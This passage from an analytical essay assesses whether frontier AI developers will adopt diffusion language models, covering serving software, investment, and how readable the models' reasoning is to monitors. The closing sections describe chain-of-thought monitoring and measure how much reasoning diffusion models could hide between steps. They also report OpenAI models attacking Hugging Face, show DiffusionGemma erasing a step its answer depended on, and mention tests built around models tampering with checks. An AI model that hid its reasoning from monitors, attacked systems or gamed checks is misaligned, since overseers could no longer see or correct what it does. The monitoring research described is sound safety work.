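Fast-dLLM, a method from 2025, recovered most of the saving without retraining the model. It relies on keys and values changing little from one step to the next. It fills in the answer block by block, computing keys and values for the whole text at the start of each block and reusing them while it denoises that block. With blocks of 32 tokens and a cache of the text on both sides, most steps process 32 positions instead of 5,120. The stored values are slightly out of date, so the output can differ from what the model would write without the cache. LMSYS called Fast-dLLM an excellent research tool but said it lacked the batching, scheduling and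 support for multiple processors that a commercial service needs.

Models designed around blocks, such as DiffusionGemma, don't need the approximation. They can also keep prompt caching, which matters a lot to paying customers. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier steps of an agent's job, and the engine saves time by reusing the keys and values it computed for an earlier request. In a fully two-way model, the prompt's keys and values depend on the answer, so two requests with the same prompt can't share them exactly. DiffusionGemma processes its prompt with causal attention, as Gemma 4 does, and vLLM's existing prompt caching worked unchanged.

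In December 2025, LMSYS said the main diffusion models were moving to block-by-block generation because two-way attention takes a lot of compute and uses the cache poorly. Researchers gave up some of the models' freedom to revise earlier text so that the models would suit existing serving methods.

### Batching and streaming

One block may need 9 denoising steps and another 17. vLLM lets each request proceed at its own pace, so a single pass can process one user's prompt, denoise another's block and store a third's finished block. In mistral.rs, a smaller open-source engine, only requests with equal context lengths share a batch, and they denoise their blocks in lockstep, according to its documentation page *Block-diffusion models*. Users' contexts seldom have the same length, so most requests would run separately.

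vLLM's instructions limit DiffusionGemma to four requests at a time. vLLM's *Google/diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it* attributes this limit to the memory reserved for self-conditioning, which carries the model's guesses from one step to the next. The software stores a probability for each of 262,144 vocabulary entries at each of 256 positions, or about 67 million numbers per request. At four bytes each, that is 268 megabytes, so a hundred requests would need about 27 gigabytes.

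The limit seems to come from a shortcut in the code, since the next pass needs only the averaged embedding at each position. Google says the embedding table has 740 million parameters, or about 2,800 numbers per token, so storing the averages would take roughly a hundredth of the memory. Google's own tests went beyond 32 simultaneous requests.

Streaming, the habit of showing text as the model writes it, also changes. An autoregressive model can send each word immediately, but a diffusion model has nothing final to send until a whole canvas has settled. vLLM's page compares the two models for one user on an H100:

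| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 53 milliseconds | 489 milliseconds |
| Generation speed per request | 205 tokens per second | 1,282 tokens per second |
| Average time for a whole request | 2.87 seconds | 0.88 seconds |

At these speeds, Gemma 4 would finish a 100-token answer in 0.54 seconds, and DiffusionGemma would deliver the whole answer at once after about 0.49 seconds. A voice assistant would still do better with Gemma 4, because it could start speaking the first ten words or so after a tenth of a second. This hardly matters for a flagship model, because half a second is a small part of the time its users spend waiting for thousands of thinking tokens before the answer begins.

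### Missing probabilities and controls

An autoregressive model supplies a probability with every token it writes, and programmers use these to judge how much confidence to place in an answer or to rank several answers. A diffusion model also computes probabilities at every step, but they refer to an unfinished draft. DiffusionGemma stops only when its uncertainty is near zero, so nearly all of its probabilities at the last step are close to 1 and reveal little about how hard the choice was.

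SGLang returns an error if a request to DiffusionGemma asks for token probabilities, includes a repetition penalty, or asks to favour or ban particular words. It accepts a temperature setting but ignores it, as does mistral.rs. A customer who raises the temperature to get 20 varied answers would get no error message, but the setting would not change the output.

vLLM's developers have found a partial substitute. Their experimental feature writes the template of an answer into the canvas and puts noise only where the answers belong. After one denoising step, the software reads off a probability distribution for each gap. This can answer several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions in one pass, with a confidence value for each. Programmers would have to rewrite their code to use it, though, and in November 2026 it was available only through a development build and an example server.

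### Tool calls that must follow a format

When an agent calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs in JSON, and one missing bracket can make the call fail. Engines for autoregressive models prevent such errors by setting the probability of every invalid next token to zero. They can tell which tokens are valid because the text so far is fixed.

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give a small example of why the method fails for diffusion. Suppose the output has to be a number two characters long. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a model that draws the positions independently can produce "..". To avoid this, the software has to judge whole combinations of tokens:

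$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) \propto \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]\ \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here $p_i(x_i)$ is the model's probability for a token at position *i*, and the first factor is 1 for valid text and 0 otherwise. If each position is equally likely to hold "1" or ".", the four combinations start at 25% each. The formula removes ".." and gives "1.", ".1" and "11" a third each.

A canvas of 256 tokens has far too many combinations to list, so Dang and Ermon describe the format as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules about which tokens lead from one state to another. The software adds up the probability of all valid ways to complete the text from each state, then draws tokens in proportion. Doing this one position at a time would take 256 steps within every denoising step, so they arranged the calculation as a tree with about eight levels. On BFCL-Live, a test of tool calls, their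 method raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter diffusion model Dream from 63.9% to 71.5% when the software picked the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled. Generation took less than 5% longer.

Real formats are harder because JSON allows an object's fields to appear in any order. An automaton has to track which fields the model has already written, so *k* required fields need at least 2<sup>*k*</sup> states, or more than a million for 20 fields. Earlier exact methods avoided this by imposing a fixed order. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the list of written fields outside the automaton and consults it during generation. On the BFCL benchmark, DiffusionGemma scored 37.27% with a fixed field order and 81.56% when any order was allowed, evidently because the fixed order forced it to write text it would not otherwise have written.

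Some engines still lacked these methods in late 2026. SGLang rejects requests for a guaranteed output format when running DiffusionGemma. mistral.rs accepts tool calls but doesn't enforce their format, even for calls marked as required. Commercial support is better, since Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists both tool calling and structured outputs for Inception's Mercury 2. A frontier developer could presumably match that, so tool calls are more a reason to delay a switch from autoregression than a reason to stay with it.

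### Software for reinforcement learning

A typical reinforcement learning system runs one program to generate rollouts and another to update the weights, then copies the new weights back to the first program. vLLM introduced standard interfaces for this transfer in May 2026. A diffusion model's weights can be copied the same way, but comparing its probabilities works differently.

The two programs do their arithmetic slightly differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates. Engineers therefore work hard to make them agree. vLLM's *VeRL-Omni v0.3.0* mentions a system in which the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens matched bit for bit throughout 200 training steps.

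A diffusion rollout has no such list of token probabilities to compare. If training follows the path the model took, the generating program has to record the canvas after each step, and the training program has to replay it. Storage is manageable, since 12 steps mean only about 12 recorded tokens for each token of text, but making the two programs agree exactly is harder. Shen and colleagues warn that processing two blocks in one pass can change the rounding enough to alter the sampler's next step. DiffusionGemma accepts tokens up to a fixed uncertainty budget, so a token narrowly accepted in one program could be rejected in the other.

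In December 2025, LMSYS named evaluation and reinforcement learning as the most important engineering challenges in training LLaDA 2.0 Flash, a 100-billion-parameter model. It added diffusion to SGLang partly because the engine already worked well with reinforcement learning software. Google must have solved enough of these problems to train DiffusionGemma, but the toolkit it released covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from finished examples. Other frontier developers would probably have to build the rest of the tools themselves.

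### Converting a finished model

Converting an existing model avoids the need to train a new one from scratch, which would otherwise be the largest obstacle to switching. Google started with the final released weights of Gemma 4, which was already trained for conversation and reasoning, and the conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

The first stage trains the network to repair canvases of damaged text. The network reads the clean text with causal attention, as Gemma 4 does. When repairing a canvas, the network can attend to that canvas and the clean text before it, but not to other damaged canvases.

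According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model couldn't denoise text at all before this stage. It learned to give good answers without thinking after a moderate amount of training. Learning to think took much longer, because at first the model tended to stutter or loop when it wrote a long chain of reasoning.

The converted model can still write from left to right, since it continues to read prompts and finished blocks with causal attention. Google's fine-tuning toolkit protects this ability by adding an ordinary next-token loss to the denoising loss:

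$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})\ -\ \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256} \log p(x_i \mid \text{noisy canvas},\ \text{earlier text})$$

The first sum covers all *N* tokens of the training text, and the second covers one canvas chosen at random.

Quality fell moderately in Google's benchmarks, by an average of 3.9 points when the converted model generated text from left to right and 8.3 points when it used diffusion.

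### How strong the lock-in is

Switching can be almost trivial for customers. DiffusionGemma on vLLM and Mercury 2 on Azure both work with the standard OpenAI client library, so a programmer may only have to change the address and model name. vLLM also reuses Gemma 4's existing code for recognising tool calls and separating the thinking from the answer. An engine that silently ignores a setting is less compatible than it appears, but developers can fix that without retraining the model.

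For a frontier developer, the cost of the software is real but modest compared with that of the model. If computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, converting a flagship model that cost $1 billion to train to diffusion could cost up to about $100 million. That figure might double, because each noisy canvas needs a clean copy beside it. A failed attempt would waste that money, but the developer could still sell the original model.

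Conversion becomes risky when the converted model replaces the original, because Google's converted model lost the most points on hard problems, and better tools would not recover them.

The developer would also have to repeat much of the work whenever the base model changed. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November. If each update had to be converted and tested again, the diffusion version would either come out after the original or delay it. The developer could instead apply each update's extra training directly to the diffusion version, but would then depend on the less mature reinforcement learning software for diffusion models.

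The lock-in is therefore fairly weak. The tools could delay a switch and make it more expensive, but they would not stop a developer that had a diffusion model as good as its flagship. They matter more while diffusion offers only a twofold speedup, because developers can more easily postpone a modest gain.

### Models that write both ways

The easiest way to adopt diffusion is to use it for only part of the work. Users of DiffusionGemma already do this by hand. In *Community Docker adds support for DiffusionGemma*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, one user found the model about six times as fast as Gemma 4 for long outputs. For short outputs after long inputs, the gap was much smaller, with DiffusionGemma generating about 30 tokens per second and Gemma 4 generating 24. That user recommended diffusion for long texts in bulk and an autoregressive model for extracting short facts. These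 are one person's measurements on one machine, but they are consistent with vLLM's figures, in which more than half of DiffusionGemma's average response time passes before the first token appears.

A company could automate that choice for each request. With DiffusionGemma, one copy of the weights can serve both modes, which saves memory. But the hard requests would go to converted weights, which are weaker than the original even in left-to-right decoding. A developer that wanted no loss on hard problems would have to pay to serve the original model as well.

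Switching within an answer is also possible in principle. DiffusionGemma stores finished text in the same form in both modes, so the software could change modes at the end of any canvas without processing the earlier text again. A model might work through the difficult algebra from left to right and then write out the program or the final report by diffusion. If it writes a share *f* of its tokens by diffusion, and diffusion is *s* times as fast, the answer takes

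$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

of the original time. With diffusion 2.3 times as fast as a well-drafted autoregressive model, writing half the tokens that way would make the whole answer only 1.4 times as fast. At 80% it would be 1.8 times as fast, but most of the reasoning would then have to come from diffusion too, because reasoning makes up most of a long answer. Google proposes such hybrids without reporting any scores for them, and somebody would also have to train the model, or a separate router, to recognise when it can safely switch.

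A developer could also copy the mode in which NVIDIA's Nemotron drafts by diffusion and checks its own draft, or use diffusion only for a flagship model's final answers. Neither would count as level 3, but both would be far easier to introduce than a full switch, and either could satisfy a developer for years if customers were content with the speed.

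## Who is investing, and in what

Existing software can delay a switch to diffusion but probably can't prevent one. It matters more whether any frontier developer wants diffusion enough to pay for it, and the best public evidence of that is what companies have released and bought. By late 2026, Google had published one open diffusion model, Inception was selling its fourth version of Mercury, and Nvidia was reportedly negotiating to buy Inception.

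| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Inception | Mercury 1 | not disclosed | commercial product |
| May 2025 | Google | Gemini Diffusion | not disclosed | demonstration |
| by December 2025 | Ant Group | LLaDA 2.0 Flash | 100 billion | open weights |
| February 2026 | Inception | Mercury 2 | not disclosed | commercial product |
| by mid-2026 | Nvidia | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | 14 billion | open weights |
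| June 2026 | Google | DiffusionGemma | 25.2 billion | experimental, open weights |
| September 2026 | Inception | Mercury 2.5 | not disclosed | commercial product |
| October 2026 | Inception | Mercury 3 | over 40 times Mercury 1 | commercial product |

### Google's experiments and its main models

Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. Willison tried the preview and recorded 857 tokens per second. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* rated Gemini Diffusion's quality on par with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest models at the time. The article, published in February 2026, noted that Google had said nothing more about the experiment. Four months later, Google released DiffusionGemma, so its researchers had evidently kept working on diffusion.

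Google has made only modest claims about the new model's significance. Omar Sanseviero's launch post, reproduced by gihyo.jp (2026), called it "our first exploration with open diffusion text generation models". Google's documentation describes it as an experimental open model that explores text diffusion. Neither commits Google to a successor or mentions using diffusion in Gemini, the family that includes Google's flagship models.

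Google announced its flagship model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) covers the model's size, benchmark results and limited release. Hindustan Times reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which followed in October, has worked on engineering problems for days at a time inside Google. Neither article mentions diffusion, so we can only infer that Argon and Carbon write from left to right. The name "Gemini Diffusion" hints that Google means to bring diffusion into Gemini eventually, but that is also only an inference.

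Google's recent troubles could push it towards diffusion or away from it. According to Khaleej Times, the company has shifted its message from Gemini's capabilities towards its lower cost, and diffusion would suit that message if it made generating text cheaper under heavy load. But Argon arrived after months of delay, during which DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside and several of Gemini's leaders left. A team trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic has good reason not to change how its best model generates text at the same time.

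### Inception's customers

Inception is the only company discussed here that depends on text diffusion succeeding. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Aditya Grover of UCLA and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell founded it in 2024. Kuleshov also wrote some of the clearest explanations of how diffusion language models work, and Ermon co-wrote the research on making them follow output formats. Both would profit from a switch to diffusion, so their forecasts deserve more caution than their technical work.

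In November 2025, Inception announced that it had raised $50 million. Menlo Ventures led the round, and the other investors were Mayfield, Innovation Endeavors and the venture arms of Nvidia, Microsoft, Snowflake and Databricks. The last four companies sell computing or data services, so they can profit from faster models without having to replace a flagship model of their own.

Inception then released three versions of Mercury in about eight months. The model's maximum input grew from 128,000 tokens in Mercury 2 to 260,000 in Mercury 2.5 and 1 million in Mercury 3. In September, Inception said that thousands of developers had built with Mercury 2, that dozens of large companies used it in production, and that usage had grown more than tenfold since its launch in February. Inception didn't give a starting figure, so the growth could be from a very small base.

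The named customers mostly use Mercury where someone is waiting for an answer. OpenCall, which makes AI agents for phone calls, says its median response time fell from 0.4 seconds to under 0.2 after it switched. Lorikeet uses Mercury 3 for customer support, and RevisionDojo uses it to give students hints and marked answers. Inception selected these testimonials too.

Augment Code, which makes programming tools, is the most informative customer for this forecast. It uses Mercury to condense long sessions, choose which model should handle a request, and search for tools. Condensing a session used to take about 150 seconds and now takes 27, at a tenth of the cost. Inception describes this market as one where one model plans or writes the code while others do the supporting work. Mercury could take over much of that supporting work without any change in how flagship models reason.

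Inception's Mercury Router also depends on this division of labour. It sends each prompt to whichever open or closed model has the best mix of quality, speed and cost. The company has also added Mercury Voice, for spoken conversation, and Mercury Decide, for sorting large numbers of items into categories. Most of its additions are for jobs where a small delay matters, though it may still hope to compete with the flagships.

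### The offers for Inception

Larger companies have been trying to buy Inception since at least the spring of 2026. Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft was in discussions with the start-up and that SpaceX had also courted it. Inception had hired a bank and wanted more than $1 billion.

Microsoft's search for talent could easily explain its interest, even if it doesn't believe diffusion will win. Reuters' sources said it wanted to build a cutting-edge model by 2027 and was looking for talent after years of depending on OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement* describes the talks similarly, as an attempt to acquire people and "architectural diversity". It groups them with Microsoft's earlier interest in Cursor, which makes a code editor and has no particular connection to diffusion.

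By November, Nvidia was the likely buyer of Inception. The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* cites three people who knew of advanced talks over a deal worth at least that much. IT之家's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾 5 亿美元，收购“比 ChatGPT 更快的 AI”公司 Inception* adds that Nvidia might pay more if Inception met performance targets, and that all three founders would probably join Nvidia. Their team might work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and on diffusion for robots. Neither company had commented, and the terms weren't final.

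I would not read much into the reported price being half what Inception wanted in May, even though it had released Mercury 2.5 and Mercury 3 in the meantime. Sellers usually ask for more than they get, and the reported $500 million is a minimum that excludes possible bonuses.

### Nvidia's reasons and the Chinese models

Nvidia trained Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, co-wrote research on speeding up Google's DiffusionGemma, hosted the model for programmers to try, and invested in Inception a year before the reported talks. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Down 40% From October Peak Amid China Spying Crisis* says those talks began before Jensen Huang's brief departure as chief executive in November, so the change in leadership didn't prompt them.

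As a chip company, Nvidia has a reason to invest in diffusion that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Diffusion probably speeds up a model more on Nvidia's graphics processors than on rival chips such as Cerebras' wafers. If customers wanted diffusion models for quick answers, Nvidia's processors would compete better in the part of the market where Cerebras is strongest. Nvidia could earn back the price of Inception that way even if every flagship model stayed autoregressive.

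Inception would also be one of several Nvidia purchases. Constantin (2026) describes early talks over Reflection AI, another AI start-up, in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. In September, Huang (2026) announced a $12.93 billion deal for Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that Nvidia's next large model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in 2027 with a new architecture and up to five times the throughput. The article says the design keeps its speed as the context grows and serves more users per processor, but doesn't call it a diffusion model. Those traits would fit a more efficient form of attention at least as well as diffusion, whose advantage tends to shrink as more users share a processor. The announcement came weeks after the reports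 about Inception, too late for Inception's staff to have had much influence on the model.

In China, ByteDance has built Seed Diffusion, a research model, and Ant Group has released the largest open diffusion models, LLaDA versions with 100 billion parameters. Any developer can download Ant's weights and study diffusion at that size without first training such a model, so a company can learn a good deal about the method while spending almost nothing on it.

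### OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Of these four, xAI has the closest known link to text diffusion, through its owner. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and three people told Reuters that SpaceX had courted Inception. This is a weak sign of interest in diffusion, because SpaceX was also pursuing Cursor in the same period and may have wanted capable AI teams of any kind.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are harder to judge. Inception's *When Every Millisecond Matters* says the company's team includes people from OpenAI and Meta AI. This shows that some researchers left large companies for a diffusion company, but not what those large companies are working on now.

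A thorough search that found no papers, hires or job notices on text diffusion would prove little about a closed developer. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious diffusion project, and that such a project would leave a public trace 30% of the time. Finding no trace should lower the estimate only to 41%. A lack of news can mislead, as it did during Google's year of silence before DiffusionGemma.

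A developer could also easily hide a trial, because repeating Google's conversion of Gemma 4 on a small model of its own would not noticeably change its spending. Silence is better evidence that a company has no finished product than that it has run no trials, because a company selling a much faster model would want customers to know. Even then, it might advertise the speed without disclosing the method.

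### The case for diffusion

In a statement insideHPC (2025) published with the funding news, Ermon said training and deployment were getting faster, but inefficient inference (running the finished model) was becoming the main barrier to wider use. He called diffusion "the path forward". In the same article, Tim Tully of Menlo Ventures, which led the round, said companies could already deploy diffusion models at scale.

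When Inception launched Mercury 2, it argued that writing one token at a time puts a low limit on speed, and that this constraint gets worse as models reason for longer (*Inception lance Mercury 2*, 2026). The industry has responded by investing billions in special chips, better serving software and smaller models, all of which Inception regards as ways to get more out of the same token-by-token loop. Inception says a diffusion model does more useful work in each pass, so its speed comes from the model and doesn't require special hardware.

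The premise about longer reasoning is sound, but the claim about a low ceiling is less convincing now that specialised chips and speculative decoding have made autoregressive models much faster.

Inception also claims that diffusion needs fewer processors, so a company can serve more users with the same equipment or run a larger model at the same cost. This is true when processors are lightly loaded, but most tests published so far suggest the opposite for busy processors, and frontier developers run the busiest services.

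Apart from cost, Ermon argues that models have become far more capable in recent years, but that progress in using them where answers must come quickly has been much slower. If he is right, faster reasoning would open up new uses as well as make existing ones cheaper. Inception's voice and tutoring customers are evidence for this, but their needs are a better reason to build a good fast model than to rebuild a flagship.

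Hiner (2026) writes in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that diffusion models are advancing rapidly and could match traditional frontier models within a year. Mercury 3 would probably have to improve enormously for that to happen, because Inception mainly compares it with small, fast models, and the flagships will keep improving too. Mercury 3 did beat GPT-6.1 Sol in TinyFish's test, but only on 50 web-navigation tasks. Hiner leaves open whether diffusion will remain a niche for real-time uses or become a long-term challenger.

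### The doubts about size

The most direct public doubt about diffusion is whether it can produce very large models. AI researchers told Reuters that nobody yet knows, and that diffusion can be unpredictable. Reuters puts some of the largest models now in development at around 10 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as DiffusionGemma has and 100 times as many as the largest LLaDA models.

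Inception presents Mercury 3 as the answer to whether diffusion models can scale, with the slogan "Diffusion scales". Growing a model more than fortyfold without losing speed is an achievement, but the company doesn't disclose Mercury 1's size, so outsiders can't tell how large a model the result applies to. Hiner suspects that Inception keeps the number private because it is small and would lead people to underestimate the model.

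Still, the sceptics in the Reuters article point to missing evidence rather than a failed attempt. No developer has published a diffusion model with trillions of parameters, and training one from scratch would cost far more than Inception is known to have raised. Frontier developers could afford the experiment, but none has announced one. They may doubt that it would work, or they may prefer to use the same computation on a method that already does.

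### How the sums compare

Investment in diffusion is small by the standards of the companies involved. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion to its own data-centre and cloud capacity over five years. According to Reuters, a Microsoft executive testified in May that the company had spent more than $100 billion on its OpenAI investments and on building infrastructure and hosting.

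| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inception's funding round of November 2025 | $50 million |
| Reported minimum price for Inception | $500 million |
| Nvidia's stake in Reflection AI | $800 million |
| Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face | $12.93 billion |
| Microsoft's spending on OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting | over $100 billion |
| Nvidia's commitments for its own computing capacity, over five years | over $100 billion |

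Spread evenly over the five years, Nvidia's commitments come to about $55 million a day. The minimum price for Inception would cover nine days.

These sums aren't strictly comparable. The two largest cover much more than training flagship models, including the processors that answer customers' requests. Google, Nvidia and Ant Group don't break out what they spend on diffusion research, so the table also omits some diffusion spending. But the difference is so large that better accounting is unlikely to reverse it. Google's main public diffusion effort adapted a small model that was already finished.

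### Cheap options or an early start

Large companies may be treating these investments as options, which are small payments that let them act later if the industry switches to diffusion. Suppose owning the leading diffusion team would be worth $10 billion to Nvidia if the industry switched, and nothing otherwise. Paying $500 million would then make sense if Nvidia put the chance of a switch at just 5%.

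The required chance falls further if the staff are valuable in any case. Reuters reports that AI researchers can easily command tens of millions of dollars. If a deal brought Nvidia 20 people whom it would otherwise have paid $20 million each to recruit, they would be worth $400 million of the price. Nvidia would then need only a 1% chance of success to break even on the remaining $100 million. Both calculations use invented values, but they show why an acquisition at this price is weak evidence of what the buyer expects.

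The industry may instead be in the early stage of a switch. Google followed its first diffusion demonstration with a larger public effort. Nvidia moved from a minority stake to talks about buying the whole company. Mercury has grown quickly and has paying customers. New methods usually attract small sums before large ones, so a low total in 2026 doesn't rule out much higher spending later.

But a company that only wanted to keep diffusion open as an option would behave in much the same way, spending a little more whenever the results improved and stopping if they didn't. The two explanations differ in what a company would do at flagship scale, and so far no frontier developer has publicly put as much money or computation into a diffusion model as a flagship model needs. For now, keeping the option open is the better explanation of what the frontier developers are doing. Nvidia's interest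 is probably firmer, because it can profit from diffusion in small models and robots.

A purchase by Nvidia could make adoption more or less likely. Nvidia might build diffusion into its open models and free software, which would make it cheaper for OpenAI or Anthropic to try. But it would also absorb the company with the strongest reason to push diffusion towards the frontier, and might move that company's researchers to robotics.

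## Readable reasoning as a reason to hold back

A developer that can easily afford diffusion might still keep it out of its flagship model so that people can keep reading the model's reasoning. Developers search chains of thought for signs that a model is cheating on a task or exceeding its instructions. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

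Chains of thought are informative because an autoregressive model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. A long calculation therefore has to go through the text, where people can read it. A diffusion model can revise a block of text dozens of times before any of it is final, and it carries some information between steps as vectors instead of words. It might therefore do reasoning in those steps that doesn't appear in the finished text.

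### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has made the most detailed statements. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its models behave as intended in situations they didn't meet in training. He says the company rewards the outcome of reasoning but tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. This rule is about training, so a diffusion model rewarded only for its final answers would comply with it. OpenAI has also accidentally broken the rule by grading chains of thought during some reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

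A second pledge comes closer to restricting architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The quoted passage doesn't specify the limit, and OpenAI could adopt diffusion without breaking the pledge if the new model were as easy to monitor as the old one.

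Hindustan Times reports that Google uses chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. Moving Gemini to a design whose reasoning nobody could monitor would remove that safeguard, but the report doesn't mention any promise about future designs.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Some of its researchers co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) with researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring, but it gives personal views, so it doesn't commit the researchers' employers to anything. According to Google DeepMind researchers, the safety argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies heavily on effective monitoring. That gives Anthropic a reason to be careful with diffusion, but it isn't a promise to avoid it.

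All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long sequential reasoning. But all else would not be equal with diffusion, because a developer would consider it only if it were faster or cheaper.

These statements could make a flagship diffusion model harder to justify if its reasoning were less readable, though none of them forbids one. Google DeepMind has tested whether DiffusionGemma's reasoning is less readable.

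### How much reasoning could stay hidden

Engels and colleagues measured opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state that people can read. To calculate it, researchers treat the network and its sampling procedure as one circuit of simple operations, mark every point that a person could read, and find the longest path that contains no marks. In an autoregressive model, each finished token is marked, so no unmarked path is longer than one forward pass.

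The result for DiffusionGemma depends on whether the states between denoising steps count as readable. If they don't, a path of computation can run through every denoising step of a canvas without passing through a readable state.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | 0.65 times |
| Gemma 4 26B, from which Google made DiffusionGemma | 21,235 | 1 |
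| DiffusionGemma, if the states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The figure of 28.6 assumes the model takes all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16. The researchers estimate that its depth is then about a third as large, or roughly ten times that of Gemma 4. If the states are readable, the increase is 11%, which is smaller than the difference between the two Gemma 4 models in the table.

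Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. A companion document, *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, proposes a way to measure it. For a diffusion model, this measurement alone would mean little, because it could change by a factor of 26 depending on whether the company counted the model's states as readable.

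### Cutting the states down to a few words

The canvas consists of tokens, so people can read it after every step. They can't directly read the self-conditioning vectors that pass the model's guesses from step to step. These vectors could in principle contain hidden information in small differences among unlikely tokens.

Engels and colleagues removed those differences at every position and step by keeping the probabilities of the most likely tokens and giving all the others the same low probability. In tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with thinking turned on, DiffusionGemma did as well as before when they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens, or only those above 3%. With the 3% cut-off, each position can pass on at most 33 distinguishable tokens, because the probabilities of 34 would add up to more than 100%.

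A short list of tokens is useful to a monitor only if the tokens mean something. To test this, the researchers ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compared the lists with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at its own position or a nearby one. With the 3% cut-off, they could explain more than 85% of the tokens even in the first steps, which suggests that most of what passed between steps was an early version of the final text.

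The lists of eight were harder to interpret, especially late in the process. Once the model is almost certain of one word, the other seven are nearly arbitrary. They may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

These results are fairly strong evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need unreadable information to do well on these benchmarks. They don't prove that it never uses any, because the scores are averages and the cut-off could still hurt performance on a few problems. The researchers concede that their argument isn't conclusive.

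### Whether a monitor notices less

The researchers also compared how well a monitor could understand the two models from their written output. They used a set of tests that OpenAI had released partly so that other developers could report results on them. The tests come in three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt that alters the model's behaviour, then check whether a monitor can infer the change in the reasoning.
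- In a process test, every correct solution has to use one of a few known methods, such as a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of at least one.
- In an outcome test, the result itself gives the model away. If a programming task is impossible but the code passes its checks, the model must have tampered with the checks, and the monitor has to find signs of this in the text.

DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. It wrote shorter chains of thought in all these tests, which should have made it harder to monitor, because longer chains generally give a monitor more information.

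The comparison has two important gaps. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the only public outcome test, so the study doesn't show whether a monitor would catch a diffusion model cheating. The answers also ran over many canvases, and the study didn't separately measure monitorability within a single canvas, where diffusion has the most freedom.

### Reasoning out of order

The researchers followed individual answers step by step and found that the finished text can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give its answer first. In the third step, the model's prediction was split between a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a one-digit answer. The model moved to 9 in the next step, worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 over the next three steps, and corrected the answer to 8. The finished text gives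 the answer and then the reasoning, as though 8 had been the answer from the start.

The model also wrote programs out of order. It often wrote the main loop of a function first, then filled in the variables and comments above it. In another example, it spread the probability of the word "bracket" over many neighbouring positions, so the word was certain to appear but its position was not yet fixed.

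One example is more troubling for monitoring. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and replaced it with "Gold" only once those terms had settled. A monitor that read only the finished text would miss this step in the reasoning, even though the answer depended on it.

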